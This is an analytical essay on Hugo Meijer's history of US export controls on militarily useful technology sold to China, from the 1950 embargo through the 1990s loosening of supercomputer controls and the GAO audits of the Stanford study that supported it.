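# Hugo Meijer's "Trading with the Enemy" and the AI chip export controls

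## The book, and US controls on China up to Tiananmen

*Trading with the Enemy* (2016), by Hugo Meijer, is a history of how the United States decided which militarily useful technology China could buy. Meijer, who was teaching defence studies at King's College London at the time, asks how successive administrations weighed national security against trade. Export controls are a good way to study that choice, because selling an advanced computer abroad brings in revenue and supports jobs at home but may also help a rival's armed forces.

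The book has ten chapters in three parts. Part I covers the Cold War, Part II the 1990s (supercomputers, telecommunications equipment, communications satellites), and Part III China's military build-up in this century and the American response. In his own summary, *Power and Plenty in US-China Strategic Competition*, Meijer lists his evidence as 199 interviews in the United States, China and France, declassified documents, and the American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released.

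Meijer reaches two main findings. The first is that the United States has lost much of its capacity to restrict the flow of technology to China, so it can no longer practise technological containment (keeping a rival militarily behind by denying it technology) as it did against the Soviet Union. The second is that a growing number of people in Washington stopped treating security and trade as a straight trade-off and came to see narrower controls as a way to preserve the US military lead.

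The book's abstract gives its subject as policy "since 1979", the year the United States and China opened full diplomatic relations. The main account starts then, but the first chapter goes back to the Korean War.

### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that forbids selling a listed item abroad or requires a government licence for the sale. The US has two main lists. The State Department licenses items on the Munitions List, which covers military items from missiles to military radars. The Commerce Department licenses most dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. Computers are the standard example. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025), a study of the computer trade between 1968 and 1980, describes Chinese buyers who wanted computers for weather forecasting, railway design and oil exploration, and American officials who objected that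 the same machines could improve nuclear warheads and missile accuracy.

The destination matters as much as the item. From 1965 the Commerce Department sorted countries into lettered groups by strictness, and much of the history below concerns China's moves between these groups. The exporter must also say who will use the goods and for what. Officials then judge whether the stated use is credible and whether the buyer could divert the goods to military use.

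Commerce shares the decision with other agencies. According to a select committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, until 1995 the agencies decided by consensus on the applications that Commerce referred to them. An executive order that year required Commerce to send every application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and cut the maximum review time from 120 days to 90.

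During the Cold War there was a further stage abroad, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in which the United States and its allies jointly restricted technology sales to communist states from 1949 to 1994. CoCom was not based on a treaty; the Jamestown Foundation (2023) calls it a gentlemen's understanding. By the end of the 1980s it had seventeen members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They kept common lists of restricted items, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item for civilian use had to ask the others for a one-time exception.

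Gong follows two computer sales from 1975 through this system. The American firm Burroughs wanted to sell China a B-7700, a general-purpose computer with uses from hydraulic engineering to metallurgy. Because the computer had so many possible uses, the sale required strict on-site checks, which the Chinese would not accept. In September a board of the secretaries of Commerce, State and Defense refused the licence.

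The other machine, the Cyber 172, was about as sophisticated, but the French subsidiary of the American company Control Data offered it only for processing seismic data in the search for offshore oil. Approval still took seventeen months. The Chinese importer at first declined to name the users, and the State Department eventually accepted a letter instead of the formal end-user statement. Control Data offered to keep a person on site for eighteen months. In October 1976 Commerce approved the sale, and the US delegate at CoCom dropped the American objection to the French request.

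Of two comparable machines, one was approved and the other refused, largely because of the stated use and what the seller could promise about it. Politics also played a part. Mao Zedong had died the month before the approval, and senior American officials described the sale as a gesture of support for the new leadership. The computer did not reach China until September 1979.

### From embargo to arms sales

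American policy toward communist China was at first milder than the later embargo. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* recounts that President Truman's National Security Council advised against severe economic restrictions, partly because Britain was unlikely to join and partly because restrictions would push China toward Moscow. The Korean War changed this policy. The Congressional Research Service's chronology *China* (1997) dates the full embargo to December 1950, after Chinese troops had entered the war. The Commerce Department stopped all trade, and the Treasury then banned financial transactions and froze Chinese assets under the Trading With the Enemy Act, from which Meijer took his title.

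In 1952 CoCom's members adopted tighter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, a gap that became known as the "China differential". A separate China Committee administered it. The allies soon lost faith in the differential. *Beyond the Arms Embargo*, a study of European technology transfers to China, gives their reasons: the Soviet Union could pass the goods on to China, the restrictions made Beijing more dependent on Moscow, and the allies' war-damaged economies needed the trade. Britain abandoned the special restrictions in 1957, and the others followed.

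The United States kept its own embargo for another fourteen years. In a June 1957 memorandum that Gray cites, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended the differential as a way to slow China's industrial growth and the conversion of that growth into military strength. This amounted to technological containment, and the allies had already stopped cooperating with it.

President Nixon began to loosen the embargo in July 1969. He announced its end in April 1971, and from that June American firms could export wheat and non-strategic goods to China without individual licences. In February 1972, just before his visit to Beijing, the administration moved China from Country Group Z, the most restricted, to Group Y, which held the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies.

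Diplomacy was the main motive, but Gong also finds a commercial one. American rules went far beyond CoCom's, which irritated Japan and Britain and kept American companies out of a market their competitors were entering. CoCom had also adopted a second, narrower China differential in 1969, covering 42 items, to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. In March 1972 the State Department concluded that this differential hurt American firms most, because their products were the ones advanced enough to fall under it. By March 1975 only computers were left on the list.

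Full diplomatic relations followed on 1 January 1979 and a trade agreement in July. The Carter administration was divided, however, over whether to help China's armed forces. Setzekorn (2018), in *Structural Dissonance*, reconstructs the dispute from presidential papers and interviews with former officials. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, wanted a stronger Chinese army to tie down Soviet forces in Asia. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed a military relationship, and in March 1979 Secretary of Defense Harold Brown still doubted that American help could make much difference.

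US officials were already beginning to favour China over the Soviet Union when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the invasion convinced them to do so. Within weeks, Defense Secretary Harold Brown went to Beijing and announced the sale of a ground station for satellite images, which had obvious intelligence uses.

The remaining barriers fell quickly:

- In March 1980 the administration agreed to consider sales of non-lethal military equipment, such as radars and trucks, case by case. In April it gave China a country group of its own, P, with looser dual-use rules.
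- In June 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in Beijing that the United States would consider selling lethal weapons too. Haig's own officials had not expected the announcement.
- In November 1983 China moved to Country Group V, which also contained American allies. Controls on China stayed tighter than on the rest of the group, but officials could approve exports "even though they may contribute to Chinese military development".
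- In June 1984 President Reagan made China eligible for government-to-government arms sales.

The largest project Setzekorn describes was Peace Pearl, a $550 million programme to fit 50 Chinese F-8 fighters with American radar and other electronics. China also bought 24 Black Hawk helicopters for use in high-altitude regions such as Tibet. Dual-use licensing also grew. Gong reports that computers made up 22 per cent of the export licences for China that the US government processed in 1979, and 41 per cent in 1981. By 1985, according to Gray, 95 per cent of American licence applications to CoCom concerned China.

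Meijer (2015), in *Balancing Conflicting Security Interests*, argues that the usual explanation, that Washington was playing a "China card" against Moscow, is too simple. Officials also worried about strengthening China's offensive forces against the United States and its Asian friends, about the effect on diplomacy with the Soviet Union, and about whether China would cooperate on nuclear proliferation. In his account, the hard choices of the 1980s were between competing security interests as well as between security and profit.

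Setzekorn's documents support this, at least for China's neighbours. A presidential directive of September 1981 ruled out transfers that would add significantly to China's offensive power or its ability to project force. The Pentagon limited cooperation to anti-tank weapons, artillery, air defence and anti-submarine warfare. Haig complained in a memoir that the Joint Chiefs had cast "veto after veto". The Chiefs successfully argued that civilian technology for China's economy would do more against the Soviet Union in the long run than American weapons would.

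Setzekorn reports that less than $90 million worth of military equipment reached China between 1982 and 1986, though the contracts were worth hundreds of millions, and blames two bureaucracies that could not work together. Some of the gap must be due to timing, since the F-8 work was not scheduled to finish until 1995 or 1996. Relations were also souring. In October 1987 the Reagan administration stopped loosening the high-technology rules because China was selling Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. It resumed loosening them the following March, saying it was satisfied that the sales had stopped.

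### The Tiananmen sanctions

On the night of 3 June 1989 the Chinese army moved against pro-democracy demonstrators in and around Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds and perhaps thousands of people. Two days later President George H. W. Bush suspended all government and commercial arms sales to China, along with military exchanges. On 20 June he also suspended high-level official contacts and sought to delay new development bank loans to China. *China* (1998), a report by the GAO, the audit office of Congress, records that the members of the European Union also stopped military sales to China that month.

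Congress then wrote several of Bush's measures into law and added others in Section 902 of the *Foreign Relations Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 1990 and 1991*, which Bush signed on 16 February 1990. The middle column below follows the Act's list of measures Bush had already taken.

| Subject | The president's earlier steps | What section 902 required |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | Suspended all Munitions List exports | Continued suspension of licences, with an exception for civil products |
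| Satellites | Suspended licences for launches on Chinese rockets | Continued suspension |
| Police equipment | None listed | Suspension of licences for crime control and detection equipment |
| Nuclear cooperation | Stopped carrying out the 1985 cooperation agreement | Suspension of licences, transfers and technical assistance |
| Investment and trade support | Suspended action on new government insurance and finance for US investors | Continued suspension, plus a freeze on new Trade and Development Program funds |
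| CoCom rules | Opposed further loosening for China | Negotiations with the other members to suspend any loosening |

The arms ban did not cover parts that were designed for civil products and counted as defence articles only because of their destination, unless the president found that the buyer was the Chinese military or security forces. A case of this kind had already come up in July 1989, a month after the suspension, when the State Department let Boeing sell China four 757 airliners whose navigation systems had possible military uses. In October the Bush administration also let Chinese officers return to work on the F-8 upgrade at two American sites.

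A president could end a suspension by reporting to Congress either that China had made progress on political reform, including ending martial law and releasing political prisoners, or that ending the suspension was in the national interest. The second option required nothing of China. To restore nuclear cooperation, the president also had to certify that China had given clear assurances that it was not helping other countries acquire nuclear explosives, and to make the certifications that Congress had attached to the 1985 agreement.

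In his signing statement for the Act, Bush (1990) called sanctions imposed by legislation "an unwise constraint" on the president's conduct of foreign policy, and noted that the national-interest waiver allowed him to lift them. He used the waiver for satellites in April 1991.

Ordinary dual-use trade continued. The Act required the president to oppose raising the performance levels below which goods could go to China without permission, but only for six months or until a waiver, whichever came first. It still allowed trade below those levels, and exporters could apply for licences above them. In September 1991, after CoCom had shortened its control list, Commerce dropped the licensing requirement for low-level items bound for China. By early 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service, a shipment of gas turbine engines worth as much as $2 billion could go there under a general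 licence, with no individual review.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also found that France, Germany, Britain and the United States kept transferring militarily relevant technology to China after the embargoes. The GAO told Congress in 1998 that the embargoes did not bar dual-use sales, and that experts considered these imports an important source of high technology for the Chinese military.

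## What interviews and archives show about who loosened the controls

The Tiananmen sanctions left most dual-use trade with China open, and in 1993 and 1995 the Clinton administration loosened the controls on computers much further. Meijer explains this loosening with his two findings, the loss of control over technology and the change of mind in Washington.

### Four causes of lost control

Meijer gives four causes for the loss of control. The multilateral system of export controls weakened. Technology with military uses became commercial and spread around the world. China got better at making advanced goods itself. And as US trade with China grew, so did the pressure inside the United States to relax the rules.

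Meijer contrasts China with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, when the American and Soviet economies had few ties and Washington could put security first at little economic cost. With China, he speaks of the "hopelessness of containment". He also cites a 1999 report in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, warned that American military leadership depended on better access to advanced technology than any adversary had. Meijer leaves open whether losing that advantage will end American primacy.

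Domestic pressure is an odd item on this list because lobbying by American exporters only makes the government less willing to refuse a sale. A refusal would still work, whereas it achieves little if Japan sells the same computer or China builds it. A later government can regain the will to refuse much more easily than it can regain a monopoly, as the return of strict controls in 2022 suggests. In a conference paper, *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, Meijer explains that rival domestic coalitions compete to set policy and that growing trade shifts the balance of power between them.

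### The end of CoCom

CoCom had force because any member could veto another member's sale, but some prohibited sales still went through, and each member's own courts had to punish them. In 1987 news broke that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress was furious and, according to Bown (2023) in *The Return of Export Controls*, grew angrier when the Japanese courts fined Toshiba, a company with $17 billion in annual revenue, just $15,000.

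Allies also complained about the controls. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a 1984 memo from the British computer maker ICL about American "technological imperialism". ICL suggested that Washington was using security controls to keep American firms ahead of their Western competitors. American computer makers soon made the opposite complaint, that the controls handed business to foreign firms.

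The exceptions system was an older weakness in the controls. In *U.S. Export Controls Across Time*, a review essay on Meijer's book and one other, Karen Alter (2025) takes up an argument from Michael Mastanduno's 1992 history of CoCom. In the 1950s the State Department promised to be generous with exceptions to keep the allies cooperating. Members later used exceptions to open export markets, and the United States used them for its own diplomacy.

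Then the Soviet bloc collapsed, which removed the reason for the committee. In May 1991 the members agreed to drop controls on goods that were widely available outside their own countries. Johnston (1998) reports in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that they judged the best computers available outside CoCom to reach 26 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the measure that the controls of the 1990s used). The United States and Japan, the only makers of true supercomputers, applied special safeguards to machines above 195 MTOPS. The most powerful technology had therefore barely spread beyond the alliance in 1991. The controls ran into trouble because several countries learned to link smaller machines into powerful ones.

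The members disbanded CoCom in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, followed in 1996 without the veto, so each member decides its own exports. When the United States refused an American firm's sale, it could no longer block a French or Japanese rival from making it. The American firm might lose the order, and it would complain to Congress. Johnston argues that strong multilateral controls generally reduce domestic pressure, so Meijer's first cause contributed to his fourth. One supporter of tight controls told Johnston that only "one-half to one percent" of Congress backed controls that the United States imposed alone.

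The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* reports that Wassenaar's members still have difficulty reaching consensus, which has led some policymakers to favour working with smaller groups of like-minded countries.

### Run Faster and the Control Hawks

Meijer's second finding concerns how people in Washington responded to this loss of control. He calls those who wanted narrower controls on security grounds the Run Faster coalition. Meijer (2015), in *Actors, Coalitions, and the Making of Foreign Security Policy*, describes their aim as sustaining the industrial base on which American defence depends, and through it the military lead over a rising China. Step by step, the reasoning goes like this:

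1. If an American firm may not sell a product to China, China can often buy or build something comparable.
2. The refusal therefore costs the American firm revenue and costs China little.
3. High-technology firms pay for research out of revenue, so lost sales slow their next products.
4. The American military depends on the technology of those same firms.
5. Broad controls therefore wear down the military lead they exist to protect, and the government should guard a few critical items closely and let the rest go.

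The argument depends almost entirely on its first step. If China cannot get a comparable product elsewhere, refusing a sale does hurt China, and the government has to weigh that benefit against the lost revenue. The third step also needs numbers, because a firm that earns only a tiny share of its revenue from controlled sales will not cut its research much if it loses them.

The Control Hawks wanted strict controls on technology sales to China. According to Alter's summary of the book, Meijer finds most of them in Congress, with allies at think tanks and among current and former Pentagon staff. Johnston's article, written during the dispute, names people who fit this description. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, attacked the 1995 loosening of controls, and the Democratic senator John Glenn had warned since 1989 that supercomputers could let countries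 design nuclear weapons without test explosions. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control often testified on their side. The hawks came from both parties, and many of them worried more about the spread of nuclear weapons in general than about China.

They had two answers to the argument from foreign availability, which is that buyers could get a comparable item from suppliers outside US control. One was that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, whatever other suppliers do. This answer works better for India than for China, because the treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state and bans assistance only to states without that status.

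The hawks also answered that the United States could lead. In 1978 Congress required international safeguards on all American nuclear exports. European and Russian suppliers refused for twelve years before adopting the same requirement. The example shows that acting alone can work, but exporters may have to bear the cost for years, and in twelve years a computer maker would go through many generations of products.

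Both coalitions wanted the United States to stay militarily ahead, which The Foreign Service Journal (2025) describes as the core purpose of American export controls since 1949. They disagreed about whether refusing a sale helped or hurt that goal.

Meijer describes companies as "pressing in the same direction" as the Run Faster coalition, but mostly for commercial reasons. Johnston instead divides the participants into "trade promoters" and "nonproliferation advocates", which puts an official who wanted to protect the defence industry in the same camp as a salesman who wanted an order. Meijer's division is more useful if the two really had different motives, and the companies' motives, at least, are well documented.

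### The computer makers' campaign

The computer industry lobbied hard during the 1992 presidential campaign and throughout 1993. Clinton had criticised President Bush for neglecting economic security and had strong support from technology companies in California. *Change In Public Policy*, a lobbying text from the computer makers, complained that the law classed some desktop machines as supercomputers although they had less than 1 per cent of a real supercomputer's speed and capacity. CSPP, the computer makers' policy group, recommended faster licensing and continual updating of the control laws.

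A Sun Microsystems executive said in June 1993 that the company's class of machine was losing ground to Taiwanese and Korean makers, who operated outside CoCom. That September Clinton wrote to Edward McCracken, the head of Silicon Graphics, promising "a more intelligent export control policy", and the first big loosening of the controls followed within weeks.

The companies then turned to the licensing process. Luke Alexander of Sun told a House subcommittee in May 1994 that Sun's products had an average life of only 18 months. A 120-day review, the longest allowed until 1995, would have taken up more than a fifth of that time. The Council on Competitiveness, which Johnston calls pro-trade, claimed in a 1994 report that the remaining controls on powerful computers cost American companies $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. In October 1995 the administration loosened the rules again, with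 intellectual support from a Stanford study.

Johnston repeats the Council's figures without explaining how the Council reached them. They equal one job for about every $52,000 of sales. The number of jobs is exact while the sales figure is round, which suggests that someone multiplied the sales by a standard ratio. The sales figure was also small compared with the $35 billion market that the Clinton administration said its 1993 changes had opened to American firms.

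A critic of the policy also cited figures, telling a U.S. Senate hearing after the loosening that licensed exports made up less than 0.6 per cent of all American exports in 1996 and that the government approved more than 95 per cent of requests. But the approval rate does not count customers who gave up waiting or firms that never applied. The 1996 share also came after two rounds of loosening, so it cannot show how restrictive the old rules had been.

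### Cray's lost sale to India

Both sides often used the same case as evidence. In 1990 Cray Research, the American supercomputer pioneer, applied for a licence to sell a machine to India. The agencies were still arguing over the application years later, and the deal collapsed in 1993. By then India had built its own supercomputer, which it later marketed in competition with Cray.

The trade side saw this as a disaster, and Willard Workman of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called it "a horror story". Cray had lost the sale, India had got its computer anyway, and Cray faced a new competitor. The case also fit an argument that Richard Lehman, who led an exporters' group, made to Congress in November 1993. He wanted the government to lift controls when it expected foreign competition, because by the time a firm could prove a competitor existed, it had already lost much of the market.

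The nonproliferation side drew the opposite lesson, that the delay had held back India's secret nuclear weapons work. It also reasoned that India had to build its own machine because nobody else was offering an equivalent one, so American firms had not lost the market to a foreign supplier.

The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about the value of a delay of several years, and neither had good evidence on that. Johnston takes the industry's account from the congressional testimony of Cray's trade manager and the other side's from an official who asked not to be named. India had no ready substitute in 1990, as the nonproliferation side said, but it had one by 1993, as the trade side said. Judging which side had the stronger case would require knowing what Indian weapons designers could not do in the meantime, which interviews in Washington could not establish.

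### How far interviews can go

Meijer had few alternatives to interviews for a history of the 1990s, because American agencies commonly keep classified records closed for 25 years and public hearings mostly show positions that officials had already settled on. In Epstein, Link and colleagues (2022), *Roundtable XXIV-8*, a discussion of another history of export controls, the historian Alex Wellerstein says that without archives, a historian has to take a bureaucracy's final documents at face value. An interview can reveal who allied with whom, what each side gave up, and whether an official was thinking about jobs or the armed forces.

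People also tend to improve their motives in retrospect, and protecting the military lead sounds better than doing what the computer companies wanted. Meijer's account only partly matches what officials said at the time. In his letter to McCracken, Clinton promised to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands without "unfairly burdening American commerce", treating security and trade as separate aims to balance. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the China policy in 1997 by pointing to engagement with Beijing and well-paid export jobs.

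Mitchell Wallerstein, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, comes closer to the Run Faster view. He opposed the tighter computer rules that Congress was preparing in 1997, saying they would make it harder for the Pentagon to protect security without damaging the computer industry. However, he worked for a president who also opposed the bill.

Interviews and archives are much weaker evidence for Meijer's first finding. An official's belief that China could buy a computer elsewhere helps explain why the official approved the sale, but establishing whether China could in fact have bought it requires evidence about markets and machines. It is even harder to establish whether stricter controls would have slowed China's armed forces. Wellerstein calls the success of export controls a counterfactual question that nobody can answer with any confidence.

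### What the reviewers made of it

Early reviewers admired the research. Akademika, a bookseller, reprints extracts from their reviews, which are bound to be friendly. *The China Quarterly* praises Meijer's use of the interviews, and *CHOICE*, a review journal for academic libraries, highly recommends the book. By 2016, the reviewer for *Foreign Affairs* could present the Run Faster argument as common sense, stating as plain fact that American technology firms need the Chinese market to pay for the research that keeps them ahead.

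Alter, writing after strict controls had returned, is more critical. One of Alter's objections is that Meijer did his research when the departments of Commerce, State and Defense all publicly supported export control reform, an agreement Alter calls unusual. The most prominent advocate of reform was Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011. Officials interviewed in such a period may well have made the reformers of the 1990s sound more united, and more concerned with security, than they were. Clinton and Reinsch's talk of trade-offs lends some support to this objection. In a footnote, Alter names Gates's support as the only new thing in the 1990s, but it cannot explain the loosening, because Gates took over the Pentagon more than a decade later.

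Alter also argues that the hawks never went away. The record of the 1990s supports this, since Congress passed the tighter computer rules in November 1997 over the administration's objections. Sinkkonen and Haar (2026), in *The United States, China, and strategic Technologies*, found three coalitions competing over China policy in the Biden years, one of which wanted to use strategic technologies as weapons in great-power competition. Meijer claims only that a growing number of people changed their minds, which is compatible with persistent opposition. The new view did gain wide influence. Emily Kilcrease, a senior fellow at the Washington think tank CNAS, describes American technology policy in the 2000s and 2010s as a "run faster" strategy. Alter's objection is stronger against readings of the book that treat the change as permanent.

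Another criticism is that the Run Faster arguments repeated older ones. Alter traces the case against unilateral U.S. controls to the 1960s, and the argument from foreign supply to the 1970s, when Japan became a major technology exporter. Stefan Link, in the same roundtable as Wellerstein, writes that Americans rediscovered in the 1970s that military strength grows out of a capable civilian economy. According to Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, the hope that sales of high-tech goods would pay for further innovation dates to the 1980s. Borrus and Zysman (1990), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, warned that failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* argued that export controls undermined security by harming the commercial technology base,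 and cited a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the control system cost exporters $9.3 billion a year.

Alter is right that the ideas are old, but their age weakens the objection about timing. If people were already making these arguments decades earlier, Meijer's interviewees did not invent them under Gates. The question is why the old arguments won in the 1990s. Alter argues that the failures of American policy in the 1970s and 1980s had made people receptive to them. Meijer argues that control had slipped away and trade with China had grown. Both could be true, and the end of CoCom is consistent with either explanation.

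The last criticism, from Alter, is that Meijer's picture of the pro-trade camp unfairly supports a story in which anyone who disagrees with the hawks puts profit before security. Many supporters of détente believed that trade with the Soviet bloc would make the United States safer, and Reagan loosened controls on China for strategic reasons. Meijer gave much the same account of Reagan's China policy in his 2015 work on the 1980s, and the Run Faster category is meant for people who wanted looser controls for the sake of security. His description looks fair for the companies of the 1990s, which complained about market share and slow licences, but it would be unfair to the older advocates of trade, whose case was about security from the start.

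## What audits and licence records show about computers and satellites

The best evidence on the computers of the 1990s and the markets for them comes from Congress's auditors at the GAO. Their report *Export Controls* (1998) examined the Clinton administration's decision to loosen export controls on computers.

### Thresholds and tiers

The Commerce Department used a computer's speed to decide whether it needed an export licence. In 1992 the threshold was 195 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). The Clinton administration announced in autumn 1993 that it would raise this to 2,000, but settled on 1,500 in February 1994. Johnston credits the lower figure to lobbying by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, point to Japan, which protested against the American plan and would not raise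 its own threshold above 1,500.

In October 1995 President Clinton announced a new system, which took effect in January 1996 and sorted countries into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Never |
| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for all buyers |
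| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Virtual embargo |

In 1996, an American company could ship a computer of 5,000 MTOPS to a civilian university in China without a licence, but needed one to ship it to a Chinese army laboratory. The company judged which kind of buyer it had and reported the shipment to Commerce afterwards. Officials and executives told GAO that companies often lacked the information to make this judgement in China, where only the US government might know about a buyer's military ties.

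Commerce approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. Applications fell less steeply, from 459 to 125, so the approval rate dropped from 86 to 34 per cent. Presumably the easy cases no longer needed a licence, while the doubtful ones still did. Exports of these computers meanwhile rose from about 300 to more than 3,300 a year, though the auditors warned that the new rules might not explain all of the growth.

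In April 1997, William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told Congress that 47 American-made supercomputers were in use in China. GAO later counted 77 exports to China between January 1996 and September 1997, more than to any other Tier 3 country, and none had needed an individual licence.

### Diversions and the law of November 1997

The new system soon failed in Russia. In February 1997 the Russian atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had obtained several Silicon Graphics computers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The company had no export licence for them. Its head was Edward McCracken, to whom Clinton had promised a more intelligent policy in 1993. McCracken said the Russians had told the company the computers were for environmental science. Johnston notes that the laboratory's website mentioned the design of nuclear explosives. A 1995 Commerce Department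 handbook also listed the laboratory as a weapons facility.

IBM machines also reached Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 export violations and paid the maximum fine, $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial centre in the same town.

The clearest Chinese case involved a Sun Microsystems computer found at a Chinese army weapons research institute in Changsha. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, one of Sun's Hong Kong distributors had allegedly sold it without a licence in 1997. The computer was returned to the United States that November. Press reports also claimed that China had bought hundreds of machines just under the 2,000 MTOPS limit and added processors to exceed it. When GAO asked the agencies about upgrades that broke the rules, they provided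 no evidence of any.

Congress responded with the law of November 1997. An exporter now had to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Five agencies had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The company with the 5,000 MTOPS machine could still sell it to a Chinese university without a licence, but only if no agency objected. Commerce also had to check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after its delivery to a Tier 3 country.

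Reinsch described the results at a September 1998 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Agencies objected to about 15 or 16 per cent of the notices. Commerce returned most of the resulting applications because they lacked information, and many exporters did not reapply. Harold Johnson, who presented the audit for GAO, said the companies his team had asked reported no lost sales from the notice rule. Some of the abandoned applications may still have been lost sales, but Reinsch did not know whether the exporters had given up because of the paperwork or because the deals were already shaky.

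Checks on exported computers after delivery were limited. An inspector could confirm a computer's location, but scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide what it was computing. China allowed no checks until June 1998, when it agreed to consider requests one at a time. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 inspections were overdue, some for machines too old to still need controls. The official also testified that Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced computers with possible military uses.

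### Were the computers uncontrollable?

To support the 1995 loosening, the administration relied mainly on a Stanford study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. The study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already widely available and uncontrollable, and that machines of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. It also found that many American military applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or above 10,000. This made 7,000 a natural threshold, since controls on slower machines would fail but there were still important military applications to protect above that level.

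A follow-up study sets out the reasoning. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, make the case for controls depend on three premises:

1. Some important military problems need these computers, or suffer badly without them.
2. Countries that worry the United States have the skills and the military means to work on such problems.
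3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

The 1995 study addressed the third premise in most detail. It listed six factors that make a computer hard to control: its power, how easily a user can upgrade it, its size, the number sold, whether resellers handle it, and the price of a basic model. Goodman's team argued that after a computer has been on the open market for two years, owners begin to replace their machines and the maker loses track of the old ones. They then defined uncontrollability as a relation between how hard computers are to track and how willing government and industry are to pay for tracking them.

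This definition is weak because it lets a computer count as uncontrollable if nobody wants to spend money on controlling it. Senator Thad Cochran put this to Johnson at the hearing, and Johnson agreed that the definition could be read that way. The study gave no estimate of the cost, and its estimates of how many machines would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand.

GAO concluded that the study had no empirical evidence for its claim about control. GAO also found that the study covered only American uses of the machines, although its terms required an assessment of what countries of concern could do with them. The study's principal author explained that the US government did not systematically collect the data needed for that assessment.

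The administration did not follow the study's logic consistently either. It kept the threshold for military buyers in China at 2,000 MTOPS, although the study had concluded that exports of machines twice as powerful could not be controlled. Officials told the auditors that they had chosen the figure to be conservative, but had no minutes of the meetings where they chose it.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a second audit published the same day, was more definite about foreign availability. It concluded that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and only three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide. Two of the three reported no sales to Tier 3 countries, and the third did not report sales by country. A German company had made a few sales to those countries. China had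 used American technology to build at least two types of computer of its own. American officials estimated their performance at about 2,500 MTOPS and could not confirm a Chinese claim of 13,000.

American exporters also told the auditors that they had lost no sales to foreign rivals in these countries. But by then the exporters could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China, so this does not show what would have happened if they had been shut out.

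### The replies

The Stanford authors answered GAO in writing, but their position is clearest in the auditors' testimony to the U.S. Senate. According to Johnson, they thought their information was good enough for their theoretical approach. His colleague Jeffrey Phillips added that the authors admitted they had not met their own definition. Reinsch said they also had confidential sales data from companies, which they could not publish.

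The Defense Department replied that the study was "just one of many inputs" and that it had taken the security risks into account. The auditors had asked for the other inputs and received an intelligence ranking of countries by their general record on weapons proliferation, and a technical study that seemed to have played little part in the decision. Officials also mentioned an internet search but had not kept the results. Georgia Tech's page for *Building on the Basics* calls the study "much of the basis" for the 1995 changes, which is closer to GAO's view of its importance than to the Pentagon's.

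Reinsch gave the strongest reply to GAO, accepting its answer but saying that it had "asked the wrong question". GAO had used the legal test of foreign availability, which requires a foreign supply large enough to make the controls ineffective. Reinsch argued that a weapons programme needs perhaps four, five or ten computers, and that China could get that many even if no foreign industry rivalled IBM. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel that offered machines above 2,000 MTOPS.

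The point about small numbers is a good one, and it also counts against the inspections, since a few diverted machines would be enough. But it would count against the 7,000 MTOPS threshold that the administration was defending as well, because a determined buyer can usually get a few of almost anything, including machines above that threshold.

Reinsch also asked the senators to judge the study by what the market had done since. Export records show that between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 2,310 machines of 2,000 to 3,000 MTOPS, but only 268 of 5,000 to 7,000. The second figure is close to the bottom of the range at which the study said tracking becomes difficult. Including sales inside the United States would raise both numbers. Even so, the claim that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997 looks premature, while a similar claim about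 machines just above 2,000 would have been much easier to defend.

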